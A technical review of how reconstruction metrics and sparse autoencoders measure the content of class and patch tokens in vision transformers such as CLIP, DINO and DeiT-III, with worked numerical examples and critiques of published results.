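The formula sums squared errors over all dimensions before dividing, so dimensions with more variance count for more. Suppose one dimension has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, and the reconstruction has a squared error of 1 in each. The pooled score is 1 − 2/100, or 0.98. If a researcher instead scores each dimension separately and averages the results, the first dimension gets about 0.99, the second gets 0, and the average is about 0.49. Both scores are correct, but averaging gives a dimension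 with tiny variance as much weight as any other, even if it contains only noise.

### Pooling class and patch tokens

The same weighting occurs between kinds of token. Suppose each image has 49 patch tokens and one class token, each with a single dimension, and the two groups have these values:

| Group | Share of tokens | Mean | Variance | Squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
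| Patch tokens | 0.98 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Class token | 0.02 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| All tokens | 1 | 0.2 | 5.90 | 0.402 | 0.93 |

The pooled variance is 5.90. Variation within the groups contributes 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 1 = 3.94, and the distance between their means contributes 0.98 × 0.02 × 10² = 1.96. The pooled error is 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.402, so the score is 1 − 0.402/5.90, or 0.93, which is higher than either group's score.

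The pooled score is so high because placing class tokens near 10 and patches near 0 counts as explained variance, even though that difference is the same in every image. If the reconstruction output exactly 10 for every class token, it would lose all the image-specific information in those tokens, but the pooled score would fall only from 0.932 to 0.930. A pooled score can therefore be high even if the class token is poorly reconstructed.

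Subtracting each group's own mean removes the contribution from the difference between the group means and lowers the pooled score to 0.898. The pooled score is still uninformative about class tokens, because they supply only 2 per cent of the vectors, so the two groups need separate scores. In real models, the group means are likely to differ wherever class and patch tokens point in different directions. Marouani and colleagues found such a difference in direction just after the LayerNorm before attention.

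### When most of the variance is uninformative

The class token is identical for every image at the input, so its variance is zero and its variance explained is undefined. A few layers later it varies a little, and a reconstruction can score almost perfectly by capturing that small variation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reports scores above 0.999 for early class tokens in DeiT-III with only a few active latents. Such a score means that the variation is easy to reconstruct, which can be true even if the class token doesn't yet contain a rich description of the image. Researchers therefore need to report the size of the variation as well.

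A small number of outlying tokens can distort the score in a similar way. Suppose 2 per cent of patch tokens have high norms and lie 20 units from the rest, and the variance within each group is 1. The distance between the groups then accounts for 7.84 of a total variance of 8.84, so a reconstruction that records only which group each token belongs to would explain 89 per cent of the variance.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this problem in language models, where a few extreme values can put most of the variance along the first principal component. If w is that component's share of the variance, the total error divides into

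FVU_total = w · FVU_first + (1 − w) · FVU_rest.

When w is close to 1, a large error in all the other directions barely lowers the total variance explained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model, their autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33.0 per cent of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

Leaving out the outlying tokens sometimes solves the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, omitting the first position of each text reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent, but in Qwen the share remained at 99.7 per cent. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the component before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the output. At the same sparsity, the error in the other directions fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models they tested. These figures come from text models, and the size of the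 effect in a vision transformer depends on that model's spectrum.

Variance explained can mislead when important information has little variance. Suppose a token has one dimension for brightness, with a variance of 100, and another that is 1 for dogs and −1 for cars, with a variance of 1. The first principal component explains 99 per cent of the variance but loses the category, which is entirely in the dimension that explains the other 1 per cent.

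Masked-image models come close to this case. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that removing the 200 highest-variance dimensions from MAE's patch tokens improved retrieval. The remaining dimensions predicted how much of the image each object class covered almost as well as the full tokens (R² of 0.672 compared with 0.676). In other vision transformers, removing high-variance dimensions neither helped nor harmed a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) traces much of the leading variance in masked-image models to the patch's position, a pattern it did not find in DINO or DeiT-III.

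Directions with little variance are not always useful, however, so a direction's variance, whether high or low, is a poor guide to its meaning. In *Performance of Gaussian Mixture Model Classifiers on Embedded Feature Spaces* (2024), accuracy on a set of environmental sounds fell when the classifier received too many principal components, possibly because the last ones contained mostly noise.

### Variance between object classes

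To get closer to the meaning of an image, a researcher can ask how much of the variance goes with the object category. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, use a decomposition that makes this possible. Let x be a token, μ_i the average token of its image, μ_c the average for its object class and μ the average over everything. With equal numbers of images and tokens per class,

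E‖x − μ‖² = E‖μ_c − μ‖² + E‖μ_i − μ_c‖² + E‖x − μ_i‖².

The terms on the right are the variance between classes, between images of the same class, and between tokens of the same image. The between-class share is

B = E‖μ_c − μ‖² / E‖x − μ‖².

B is closer to "semantic content" than total variance is, because it excludes differences that average out within a class, such as lighting, pose and a patch's position. It is still imperfect. Boats usually appear on water, so water contributes to B, and a token can encode the number or colour of objects without raising B.

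An image has only one class token, so the last term, the variance within an image, is zero for class tokens. For patches it can be the largest term. If the three terms for patches are 1, 3 and 16, then B, the share of variance between classes, is 1/20, or 0.05. Averaging the patches of each image removes the last term and raises B to 1/4, although it adds no information about the class. A class token with a B of 0.25 would therefore score much higher than single patches but the same as their average.

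Small samples also inflate B. With C classes and N vectors, randomly assigned labels give an expected B of (C − 1)/(N − 1). For 1,000 ImageNet classes with five class tokens each, that is 999/4,999, or 0.20. With fifty tokens per class, it falls to 0.02.

Zhang and Papyan measured the three terms in the last layer of DeiT-III ViT-B models. In the ordinary model, images of the same class differed from each other much more than the classes did. They then changed some attention heads so that each token received the difference between its own value and the attention-weighted average, instead of the average alone. Changing more heads shifted variance from within images to between classes, but accuracy did not always rise with it. On ImageNet, the ordinary model scored 81.45 per cent, the model with three changed heads per layer scored 82.73, and the model with twelve scored 82.32.

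If the between-class share B is 0.04, a reconstruction with a variance explained of 0.95 could still have lost every difference between the class averages, because the missing 0.05 is larger than B. Comparing the class averages of the original and reconstructed tokens would show whether this happened.

### Spectra measured in vision transformers

No published study appears to compare the spectra of class and patch tokens layer by layer in the same model. Existing measurements each cover one kind of token, one layer, or an average over tokens.

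The most detailed figures concern the final patch tokens of a Base-size DINOv2. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses 25.6 million of these tokens from 100,000 ImageNet images. Explaining 90 per cent of the variance required 563 of the 768 principal components, and the effective rank was 579.6. By contrast, *DINO-Tok* (2025) describes DINO features as having most of their variance in a small number of components. The two results need not conflict, because the first was measured after normalisation at each patch position, which can even out large differences in variance. Differences in the models and images used may also explain part of the gap.

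In *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, Krishna Kumar (2025) found that a standard measure of variation within classes falls sharply across the final layers of a ViT-B. This is consistent with the class token's late rise in probe and clustering test results, but Krishna Kumar reports one value per model, not separate values for class and patch tokens.

Another measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe the data locally, so a curved line has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if PCA needs three components to rebuild it. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) applies this measure to averaged hidden representations in CLIP, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Across layers, intrinsic dimension had an average correlation of 0.704 with classification accuracy. The inputs were time series, so the pattern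 may differ for photographs.

A direct comparison of class and patch tokens would need the same images, layers and normalisation for both. It would also need equal sample sizes, because N centred vectors can span at most N − 1 dimensions. One way to equalise them is to draw one random patch token per image.

### Cosine similarity and substitution

Researchers sometimes report the cosine between a token and its reconstruction instead. Cosine ignores length, so a reconstruction that doubles every token has a cosine of 1, while its variance explained is 0 if the tokens have a mean of zero. Researchers also normally compute cosine without subtracting the mean. If the tokens are (10, 1) and (10, −1), a constant output of (10, 0) has a cosine of 0.995 with both but explains none of their variance.

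Even after centring, cosine similarity and variance explained are on different scales. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, as it is in PCA, a token's variance explained equals its squared cosine, so a cosine of 0.90 corresponds to a variance explained of 0.81.

Substitution tests something else. The researcher puts the rebuilt token back into the network and measures the change in its output. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, did this with the final class token of two CLIP models and measured zero-shot accuracy:

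| Dataset | ViT-B/32, original (%) | ViT-B/32, rebuilt (%) | ViT-B/16, original (%) | ViT-B/16, rebuilt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 61.07 | 58.22 | 63.96 | 63.42 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 51.76 | 48.08 | 55.06 | 51.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | 36.33 | 61.08 | 54.84 |

For the ViT-B/16, the autoencoders left 12 to 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the dataset. Accuracy fell by anywhere from half a point to more than six points.

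Accuracy can improve even as the reconstruction gets worse. When the researchers multiplied the active latents by 1.5 before rebuilding the token, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 62.69 per cent for the ViT-B/32 and 66.81 per cent for the ViT-B/16, higher than that of the original models. The same scaling would raise a reconstruction's FVU from 0.20 to 0.40 if the error were perpendicular to the reconstruction. The scaling exaggerates what distinguishes an image from the average, which helped CLIP tell these classes apart. On the other two datasets, accuracy stayed below that of the original models.

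Substitution can also mislead, because it detects only content that the rest of the network uses. CLIP's readout ignores the final patch tokens, so an autoencoder could replace all of them with zeros without changing the image embedding. The same replacement one layer earlier could change the embedding a great deal.

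## Sparse autoencoders trained on the class token, on patches and on all tokens

Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder picks different directions for different tokens, from a large learned set called its dictionary. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on class tokens alone, on patch tokens alone and on both together. The autoencoders' scores depend heavily on how they were trained, as well as on what the tokens contain, so comparing scores is not a direct way to compare the contents of the two kinds of token.

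### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a token

The encoder turns a token x into a list of activations f, one for each latent, and the decoder adds up the dictionary directions d_i in those proportions:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), then x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i.

W, b, c and the directions are all learned, and each direction has length 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent can be off or on to some positive degree. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation:

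L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The penalty favours descriptions with few active latents. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), b is zero and the token is (3, 4). The first two directions rebuild the token with activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third direction can rebuild it by itself with an activation of 5, so the penalty is smaller.

The penalty also shrinks every activation, which makes the reconstruction too short, and switches off small contributions. If a direction on its own would contribute an amount a to the token, the activation f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a contribution of 5 gives an activation of 4, and a contribution of 0.8 gives 0. If the token were ten times as long, the contributions would be 50 and 8, and the activations would be 49 and 7. A longer token can therefore activate more latents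 even if it contains the same directions in the same proportions, unless the researcher first scales all tokens to a similar length.

Top-k autoencoders avoid both effects. They keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

Besides variance explained, researchers usually report three numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The share of live latents is the part of the dictionary that ever activates on the test data, and the remaining latents are dead. Loss recovered measures how well the network performs when the reconstruction replaces the original activations:

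loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

It is 100 per cent if the reconstruction leaves the network's loss unchanged, and 0 if the reconstruction is as harmful as zeros.

### Scores for CLIP, layer by layer

In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released a toolkit for studying vision transformers, along with more than 80 sparse autoencoders and related models. For CLIP ViT-B/32, they used ImageNet photographs to train autoencoders on the residual stream after each of the twelve layers (numbered 0 to 11). Each token has 768 dimensions, and each autoencoder has 49,152 latents.

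| Layer | Class token, ReLU: variance explained (%) | Class token, ReLU: L0 | Class token, top-k with k = 64: variance explained (%) | Patches, ReLU: variance explained (%) | Patches, ReLU: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 935 | 90 | 99 | 989 |
| 6 | 92 | 424 | 92 | 99 | 1,007 |
| 10 | 74 | 534 | 86 | 72 | 89 |
| 11 | 65 | 386 | 84 | 99 | 829 |

Reconstruction scores are much higher for the patches than for the class token, except at layer 10. In ten of the twelve layers, however, the patch autoencoder used more than 768 latents on the average token, and 768 independent directions are enough to reproduce any vector of 768 numbers exactly. We can learn almost nothing about the patches from a score of 99 per cent in those layers, because the autoencoder did not have to compress them.

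Layer 10 is the exception because its penalty λ was 0.0001, more than 300 times the value in any other patch autoencoder. This reduced L0 to 89 and variance explained to 72 per cent. It is the only layer where a patch autoencoder used about as many latents as the top-k autoencoder for the class token, which explained 86 per cent of the variance with 64 latents. This suggests that late patches are harder to describe with few latents than late class tokens.

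However, the two autoencoders differ in type. On the class token at layer 10, the ReLU version explained 12 points less than the top-k version, despite using eight times as many latents. That difference is nearly as large as the 14-point gap between the class token and the patches, so the gap might vanish if both used top-k. Joseph and colleagues also released top-k autoencoders for patches (k = 64 and 128), which would allow a fair comparison, but they don't report scores for them in the paper.

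Some of the class token's low scores may come from short training. All the autoencoders trained for one pass through ImageNet, in batches of 4,096. If the batches are counted in tokens, the roughly 1.28 million class tokens provide only about 313 training steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 200. The patches provide 49 times as many vectors, enough for about 15,300 steps. Undertraining would help explain why the ReLU autoencoder at layer 11 uses 386 latents but captures less variance than the top-k autoencoder does with 64.

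The scores on the class token therefore shouldn't be taken as a limit on how well a sparse code can describe it. In the top-k series, where L0 is the same at every layer, variance explained falls from a peak of 96 per cent in layers 1 and 2 to 84 per cent at layer 11. This decline is more informative than the ReLU scores, and it suggests that the class token becomes harder to describe with 64 latents as it accumulates image content.

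### Whether the class token fills up while the patches empty

Joseph and colleagues interpret the live latents as evidence of information moving between tokens. In the class-token ReLU autoencoders, the share of live latents rises from 4.3 per cent at layer 0 to 29.5 per cent at layer 6 and almost 100 per cent at layers 10 and 11. For the patches, they describe the opposite trend, with fewer live latents in deeper layers "as information moves to the CLS token".

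The first half of this account is fairly well supported. In the top-k autoencoders, the share of live latents rises similarly from layer 1 onwards, from about 5 per cent to 98. The top-k and ReLU results differ only at layer 0, where 46.8 per cent of the top-k latents are live. Early class tokens are nearly the same for every image, so a small part of the dictionary can represent them all, while late class tokens vary in many more ways.

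The share of live features in the autoencoders trained on patches rises and falls across the layers. It is 100 per cent at layer 0, 45 per cent at layer 1, between 98 and 100 per cent from layer 2 to layer 7, and then 92, 85, 100 and 56 per cent at layers 8 to 11. The sparsity penalty also changes from layer to layer, by factors of up to 100 million, so changes in the share may reflect the settings rather than the tokens.

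The mechanism is also doubtful, because attention copies information from the patches into the class token without removing it from the patches. The patches' residual stream keeps that information unless a later update cancels it.

Autoencoders trained on all tokens are a better test because class and patch tokens share one dictionary and one penalty. For CLIP, λ was also the same in every layer except layer 2. Joseph and colleagues trained a similar series on a Base-size DINO model.

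| Layer | CLIP: L0 on the class token | CLIP: average L0 over all tokens | DINO: L0 on the class token | DINO: average L0 over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,111 | 347 | 507 |
| 1 | 27 | 1,508 | 959 | 549 |
| 4 | 157 | 2,068 | 845 | 876 |
| 6 | 321 | 1,718 | 950 | 962 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 1,293 | 839 | 835 |
| 11 | 1,189 | 1,405 | 1,084 | 1,085 |

In CLIP, L0 on the class token increases about thirtyfold. Average L0 over all tokens, almost all of which are patches, peaks at layer 4, then falls by more than a third by layer 10. Late patches therefore activate fewer latents than those in the middle of the network, which gives the account some support. But they still activate more latents than patches at layer 0, and more than the class token does in the last layer.

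DINO doesn't follow this pattern. Its class token activates 959 latents at layer 1, more than the average token, and about as many at the last layer. Yet Walmer and colleagues found that DINO's class tokens cluster by object category increasingly well in deeper layers. A class token can therefore come to represent the category without a large increase in L0.

In DINO's last two layers, L0 (the number of active latents) on the class token is within half a per cent of the average, possibly because many latents are active on every token. Those latents would then describe something that all tokens share. A token has only 768 numbers, so an L0 above 768 cannot be a count of independent pieces of information. In CLIP, the class token's L0 rises above 768 at layer 8.

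The length of the token vectors may account for part of the rise in L0 for CLIP. The class token varies little between images in the early layers, and small variations fall below the threshold of λ/2. As later layers add their updates to the token, more contributions pass the threshold. The rise in L0 would then reflect how much the class token varies, as well as how many different things it describes.

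Joseph and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the output of each MLP, and these updates show a different pattern. On the class token, their L0 rises from 37 at layer 0 to 1,115 at layer 4, peaks at 1,337 at layer 6 and falls to 966 at layer 10. At layer 4, the update activates seven times as many latents as the class token itself. The two figures come from different dictionaries, but they suggest that the class token receives complicated updates well before its own L0 becomes high. These updates may be too small at that stage to show up against the larger vector they are added to.

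### Comparing images with text

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used the same CLIP model to examine how L0, the number of active latents per token, varies within an image. Patch tokens had an L0 of 300 to 700, with higher values near the centre of the image than at the edge, even in the last layer. The class token went from having few active latents to having many more around layers 6 and 7.

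They attribute the higher values at the centre to denser information there, which is plausible because photographers usually put the subject in the centre. They also report that L0 varies widely among the patches and link this to high-norm tokens. High-norm vectors pass the penalty's threshold more easily, so a map of L0 may partly reflect the tokens' norms.

Autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a language model, averaged 20 to 50 active latents per token (L0). CLIP's class token had a similar number in the early layers, but its patch tokens had 3 to 14 times as many. In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how finely each model divides its input. About 500 active latents on each of CLIP's 50 tokens makes 25,000 per image. Spread over the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can process, that would be about 25 per token, which is normal for text.

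This calculation compares an image with a whole text, and it doesn't explain why one patch token should need 500 directions. It works even worse for class tokens. Another autoencoder, trained on the image encoder of the Kandinsky image generator, had an L0 of 122,631 on the class token. Dividing by the number of patches gives 479, but all 122,631 latents were active on a single vector, which has far fewer dimensions.

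The settings may be a simpler explanation. The CLIP autoencoders in the *Prisma* table have an average L0 of 718 to 2,068 over all tokens, while in the same group's steering study, the range is 300 to 700 for patches in the same network. Even the sparsity penalty doesn't predict L0 well. At layer 0, the patch autoencoder had a penalty ten million times weaker than the all-token one, but it used fewer latents. Joseph and colleagues list methods borrowed from language models as one possible cause of the high L0.

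### When a reconstruction improves the model

Joseph and colleagues found that the network sometimes performed better with an autoencoder's reconstructions than with the original tokens, even though the autoencoder discards part of each token. With the top-k autoencoders for CLIP's class token, the loss was slightly below the original from layer 7 onwards. The largest change was at layer 11, where the loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578, which is a loss recovered of 103 per cent. They suggest that the autoencoder may remove noise.

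The original CLIP's starting loss is surprisingly high for a model that classifies images well. It is barely below ln 1,000, or 6.908, the loss of a model that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability. The cause is probably the temperature, a learned factor by which CLIP multiplies its image-text similarities before turning them into probabilities. This factor is about 100 in the released models. Joseph and colleagues do not report whether they applied it, but given the high loss, they very likely left it out.

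Without it, the loss on an image with correct class c is

L = ln Σ_j exp(s_j − s_c),

where s_j is the image's cosine similarity to class j. Suppose the similarity is 0.300 for the correct class and 0.154 for each of the other 999. The model is right by a clear margin, but the loss is 6.762, almost exactly the reported value. With similarities multiplied by 100, the loss would be about 0.0005. Even if the correct class had a similarity of 1 and every other class −1, the loss without the factor could not fall below 4.91.

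On this compressed scale, an improvement of 0.0044 is about 3 per cent of the distance between the original model and chance, and it need not change any predictions. Suppose the autoencoder removes a part of the image vector that has little to do with any class name, and the vector becomes 3 per cent shorter. Every cosine similarity then rises by about 3 per cent, because cosine similarity divides by the vector's length. The loss falls by about 0.0044, but the ranking of the classes stays the same. Such a change could reasonably count as removing noise.

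A good reconstruction of the class token does not reliably preserve classification accuracy. In the substitution test from *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis and colleagues also used 64 latents for this CLIP model, and accuracy fell on all three datasets. Their dictionaries had 3,072 latents rather than 49,152, and they tested different images, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other.

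In DINO, the starting loss of 1.885 is well away from chance, which makes changes easier to interpret. Reconstructing all tokens lowered the loss at five of the twelve layers, to 1.869 at best (layer 7), and raised it at the other seven, to 2.006 at worst (layer 2). Any benefit from removing noise is therefore small and depends on the layer.

### Why the patches recover almost all of the loss

The patch autoencoders for CLIP recover at least 98.8 per cent of the loss at every layer, including layer 10, where they explain only 72 per cent of the variance. The recovery at layer 11 is necessarily 100 per cent, because CLIP's readout doesn't use the final patch tokens.

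Zeroing only the final patch tokens could not have changed the loss either, but the reported loss with zeros at layer 11 is 6.9086, which is chance level. The baseline must therefore have removed the class token too. This loss is identical for the class-token and patch autoencoders at every layer, which suggests that it was always measured by zeroing the whole residual stream.

Dividing by the damage from zeroing all tokens makes a reconstruction of only some tokens look better than it is. For the early class token, it also hides how little the network's loss depends on that token. At layer 0, the ReLU autoencoder failed to reconstruct 18 per cent of the class token's variance but recovered 99.998 per cent of the loss. This could mean either that the reconstruction kept what matters or that the network can do without most of the token's content at that layer. The experiments that shuffled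 early class tokens between images favour the second explanation.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested the earlier layers, by rebuilding CLIP's class token after every layer and comparing the result with rebuilding it only after the last. On everyday objects (CIFAR-100) and bird species (CUB-200), the difference in accuracy was less than a point for both a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/16. On Tiny-ImageNet, rebuilding at every layer lowered accuracy by a further 5.8 points in the ViT-B/32 and 1.9 in the ViT-B/16. Errors in the earlier class tokens therefore did little extra damage in most cases, perhaps because later layers used the patches to replace the missing content.

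### A controlled comparison in DeiT-III

Zhang used one type of autoencoder for all tokens, which removes the largest difficulty in the CLIP comparison. The model was DeiT-III B/16, and the activations came from the last of its twelve blocks. The autoencoders were BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest activations in a whole batch, so that tokens use k latents on average but some use more than others. With k = 128 and 24,576 latents, variance explained depended on the training tokens:

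| Training tokens | Variance explained | Live latents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.993 | 14.1 |
| All tokens | 0.948 | 63 |
| Patch tokens | 0.947 | – |

Zhang does not state which tokens the scores refer to. Each autoencoder was probably scored on the kind of token it was trained on, which would explain the nearly equal results for patches and all tokens, since 196 of the 197 tokens in each image are patches. It is much less likely that all three scores refer to class tokens. That would mean that a dictionary trained only on patches rebuilt class tokens almost as well as patches are usually rebuilt, and that adding class tokens to the training data made almost no difference.

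On that interpretation, the patch autoencoder leaves about seven times as much variance unexplained as the class-token autoencoder. This is the best available evidence that a late class token is easier to describe with a few directions than a patch token. It agrees with the uncertain comparison at layer 10 of CLIP, but the 99 per cent scores for CLIP's patches seem to show the opposite.

A token that is easy to reconstruct may, however, contain little information. DeiT-III's training requires the final class token only to separate 1,000 classes, and a token that mostly recorded the class could be rebuilt from very few directions. Halving the active latents to 64 lowered variance explained only to 0.990, and 32 still gave 0.987. Enlarging the dictionary from 12,288 to 49,152 latents made almost no difference. CLIP's final class token, which has to match free-form captions, reached only 0.84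 with 64 active latents. The models' different training probably explains part of this gap, but the autoencoders' training may also contribute, since Zhang's class-token autoencoder was trained for 120,108 steps.

The share of latents that are live on the class token rises with depth in DeiT-III, as it does in CLIP. It was 0.07 per cent after block 3, 0.15 after block 5, 0.79 after block 7, 11.3 after block 9 and 14.1 after block 11. For block 3, this is about 17 latents, of which 16 are active on an average image. For block 5, it is about 37, of which 31 are active. Nearly the same latents therefore describe an early class token in every image, in different proportions. The description uses few latents, but it is hardly sparse in the intended sense of selecting different directions for different images.

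In both models, which were trained in different ways, the class token activates more of the dictionary as depth increases. The share it finally activates differs widely, at about 98 per cent in CLIP's top-k autoencoder and 14 per cent in DeiT-III. Dictionary size, training length and the way an autoencoder revives dead latents all affect this share, so it is a poor measure of how many concepts a class token contains.

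### Scores that change with the weights and the images

A little further training can change the reconstruction score even within one architecture. Zhang fine-tuned the original DeiT-III on ImageNet labels for two more epochs without pruning any weights. An autoencoder trained on the new class tokens explained 96.1 per cent of the variance, down from 99.3 per cent, so the unexplained part grew about fivefold. The live share rose from 14.1 to 24.5 per cent, while the model's accuracy fell only from 83.7 to 81.6 per cent. A difference of a few points between two backbones is therefore weak evidence that one architecture stores information more simply than the other.

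The choice of images can have an even larger effect. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one autoencoder on CLIP class tokens from CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet together. It left about 21 per cent of the variance unexplained on CIFAR-100 and 44 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet. On CUB-200, the error was about 1.93 times the variance, so always predicting the average class token would have given a smaller error. Separate autoencoders for each dataset left at most about 30 per cent unexplained in the ViT-B/16.

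Birds made up only a small part of the training data, so the shared dictionary probably had few directions for telling them apart. Class tokens from 200 kinds of bird are also likely to lie closer together than those from a general collection of images, so an error of the same size matters more. A class-token score on ImageNet therefore does not measure how well the same dictionary would describe finer differences, even though the network and the token are the same.

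## What the features of each kind of token respond to, and which layers build them

Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the images that activate it most, mapping where in an image it is active, finding a word for it, or changing it and measuring the effect on the output. Counting the latents active on a token is not enough, because a class token with 64 active latents could combine 64 parts of objects or 64 kinds of texture.

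### How researchers interpret a latent

Researchers usually start interpreting a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. In one autoencoder trained on the class token of a Large CLIP model, a latent's top images include Italian writing, ambulances and a dog photograph with a watermark ending in .it, Italy's internet domain. "Italian" fits them well, but there are many ambulances only because ImageNet has an ambulance class. Top images depend on the collection searched, and they show only the strongest activations. They can also leave the cause unclear, as Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics*, because a latent labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or just to fur.

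A patch map, which shades each patch by a latent's activation there, can mislead readers about what the latent responds to. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes "Elsewhere" latents in DINOv2, which are active on most of the image except the object. On the map, a latent that matters for recognising rabbits therefore looks like a grass detector. When the researchers masked the rabbit, the latent was no longer active, so it depends on an object outside the patches where it is active. A class token has no location, so its latents have no patch map.

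A quicker way to label a latent in CLIP is to find the word whose text vector is closest to the latent's direction. However, some word is always the closest, even when the direction has no clear meaning. The comparison also makes sense only in the space that images and text share, and directions from middle layers or from patch tokens are not in that space without further processing.

Changing a latent tests whether the network uses it, but redundancy and unfamiliar inputs can make the result misleading, as in activation patching. An effect on the output also doesn't show what the latent represents. For example, switching off a latent for water could lower accuracy on boats as much as switching off one for sails.

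### PatchSAE and the problem of pooling

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) combined several of these methods in PatchSAE, an autoencoder with 49,152 latents. They trained it on the layer 11 outputs of a 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/16, using the class token and all 196 patch tokens.

They summarised each latent by its label entropy,

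H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on images with label c. The entropy is 0 if all the images have one label, and ln 10, or 2.30, if the activation is spread evenly over ten. Among the latents that made sense to the researchers, those with low entropy tended to represent a single class and those with higher entropy a shared style. But many rarely active latents with high entropy had no clear meaning, so a high value does not distinguish a style from noise.

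To describe a whole image, Lim and colleagues count the tokens on which a latent is active. If h_j(s) is the activation of latent s on token j and τ is a small threshold, the image-level activation is

a(s) = number of tokens j with h_j(s) > τ.

A latent that is strongly active on two patches of a hen's head scores 2, and one that is weakly active on 120 patches of grass scores 120. A latent that is active only on the class token scores at most 1. The count is therefore high for latents that cover a large area and very low for those specific to the class token, even though the training data included the class token.

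Adding these counts over the training images of a class ranks the latents for that class. Lim and colleagues used the rankings to decide which latents to keep when they replaced the tokens after layer 11 with reconstructions. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 68.25 per cent with the original tokens, 64.82 with all latents on and 0.1 with all off. Switching off the top latents for each image's class lowered accuracy sharply. Switching off the same number of random latents, or of the latents most active across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number became large.

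The random latents are a weak control because most of the 49,152 latents are inactive on any given image, so switching them off changes nothing. The dataset-wide latents are a better control because they are often active. Removing them did little harm, which supports the conclusion that some latents are specific to a class.

The reverse test, which keeps only the top latents for the class, is harder to interpret because the researchers used the correct class to choose which latents to keep. If a picture shows a hen and only the latents typical of hens stay on, the mask has removed much of the evidence for other classes. Both tests changed all tokens together, so they do not show whether the class information was already in the class token or still in the patch tokens, from which the last layer could collect it.

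PatchSAE also shows that active latents alone do not determine the answer. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with MaPLe, which adapts CLIP to a new task by adding learned tokens to its image and text encoders. On flower species, MaPLe raised accuracy from 56.32 to 88.07 per cent, but nearly the same latents were most active for each class before and after adaptation. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. Some of the new connections may lie in the text encoder, since MaPLe changes the class vectors that CLIP compares with the image.

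### Latents that belong to one kind of token

Fel and colleagues also trained one dictionary on all tokens, but looked at which latents activate on which tokens. They used DINOv2 Base, with one class token, four registers and 256 patches per image. The dictionary had 32,000 latents, about eight of them active on each token, and explained more than 88 per cent of the variance. Over 1.4 million images, they measured how each latent's activation was distributed across the 261 token positions.

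Most latents were not tied to particular positions. Hundreds were active only on registers, where they responded to properties of the whole picture such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. Only one was active exclusively on the class token. It was active for every image and closely related to the class token's position vector, so Fel and colleagues suggest it works as an identity marker.

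So in this dictionary, the class tokens of a rabbit image and a fox image differ mainly in latents that are also active on other tokens. This is evidence against the class token having its own separate features for image-level meaning, at least in DINOv2. The class token could still be a good summary of the image, because a summary can be made of the same features as the tokens it summarises.

The contrast with registers may partly reflect how the latents were learned and counted. Registers can have very long vectors, and squared error gives long vectors more weight, so training may have assigned more of the dictionary's directions to them. Registers also supply four times as many training vectors as the class token, but that difference is too small to explain why they have hundreds of exclusive latents and the class token has one. The test for exclusivity is also strict, so a latent that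 is active on thousands of class tokens and a handful of patches does not count as a class-token latent.

Fel and colleagues estimated how much each latent matters for a task by multiplying its average activation by its alignment with a linear classifier for that task. "Elsewhere" latents were among the three most important for several ImageNet classes. The fifty most important for segmentation all followed the outlines of objects, and the most important for depth responded to perspective, shadows or changes in texture. Local patch latents are therefore often meaningful, even though an ImageNet label would not describe them.

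### Class-token latents and unfamiliar images

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) studied only class tokens, to detect out-of-distribution images, which differ from the training data, for example because they show something outside the model's classes. The paper trained a top-k autoencoder with 7,680 latents, 128 of them active per image, on the class tokens of a ViT-B/16 classifier.

For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Oh and colleagues took the 5 per cent of latents with the highest average activation as the class's core latents. Different classes shared almost no core latents, except for related classes such as breeds of cat. The researchers infer that the autoencoder gives each class its own set of latents.

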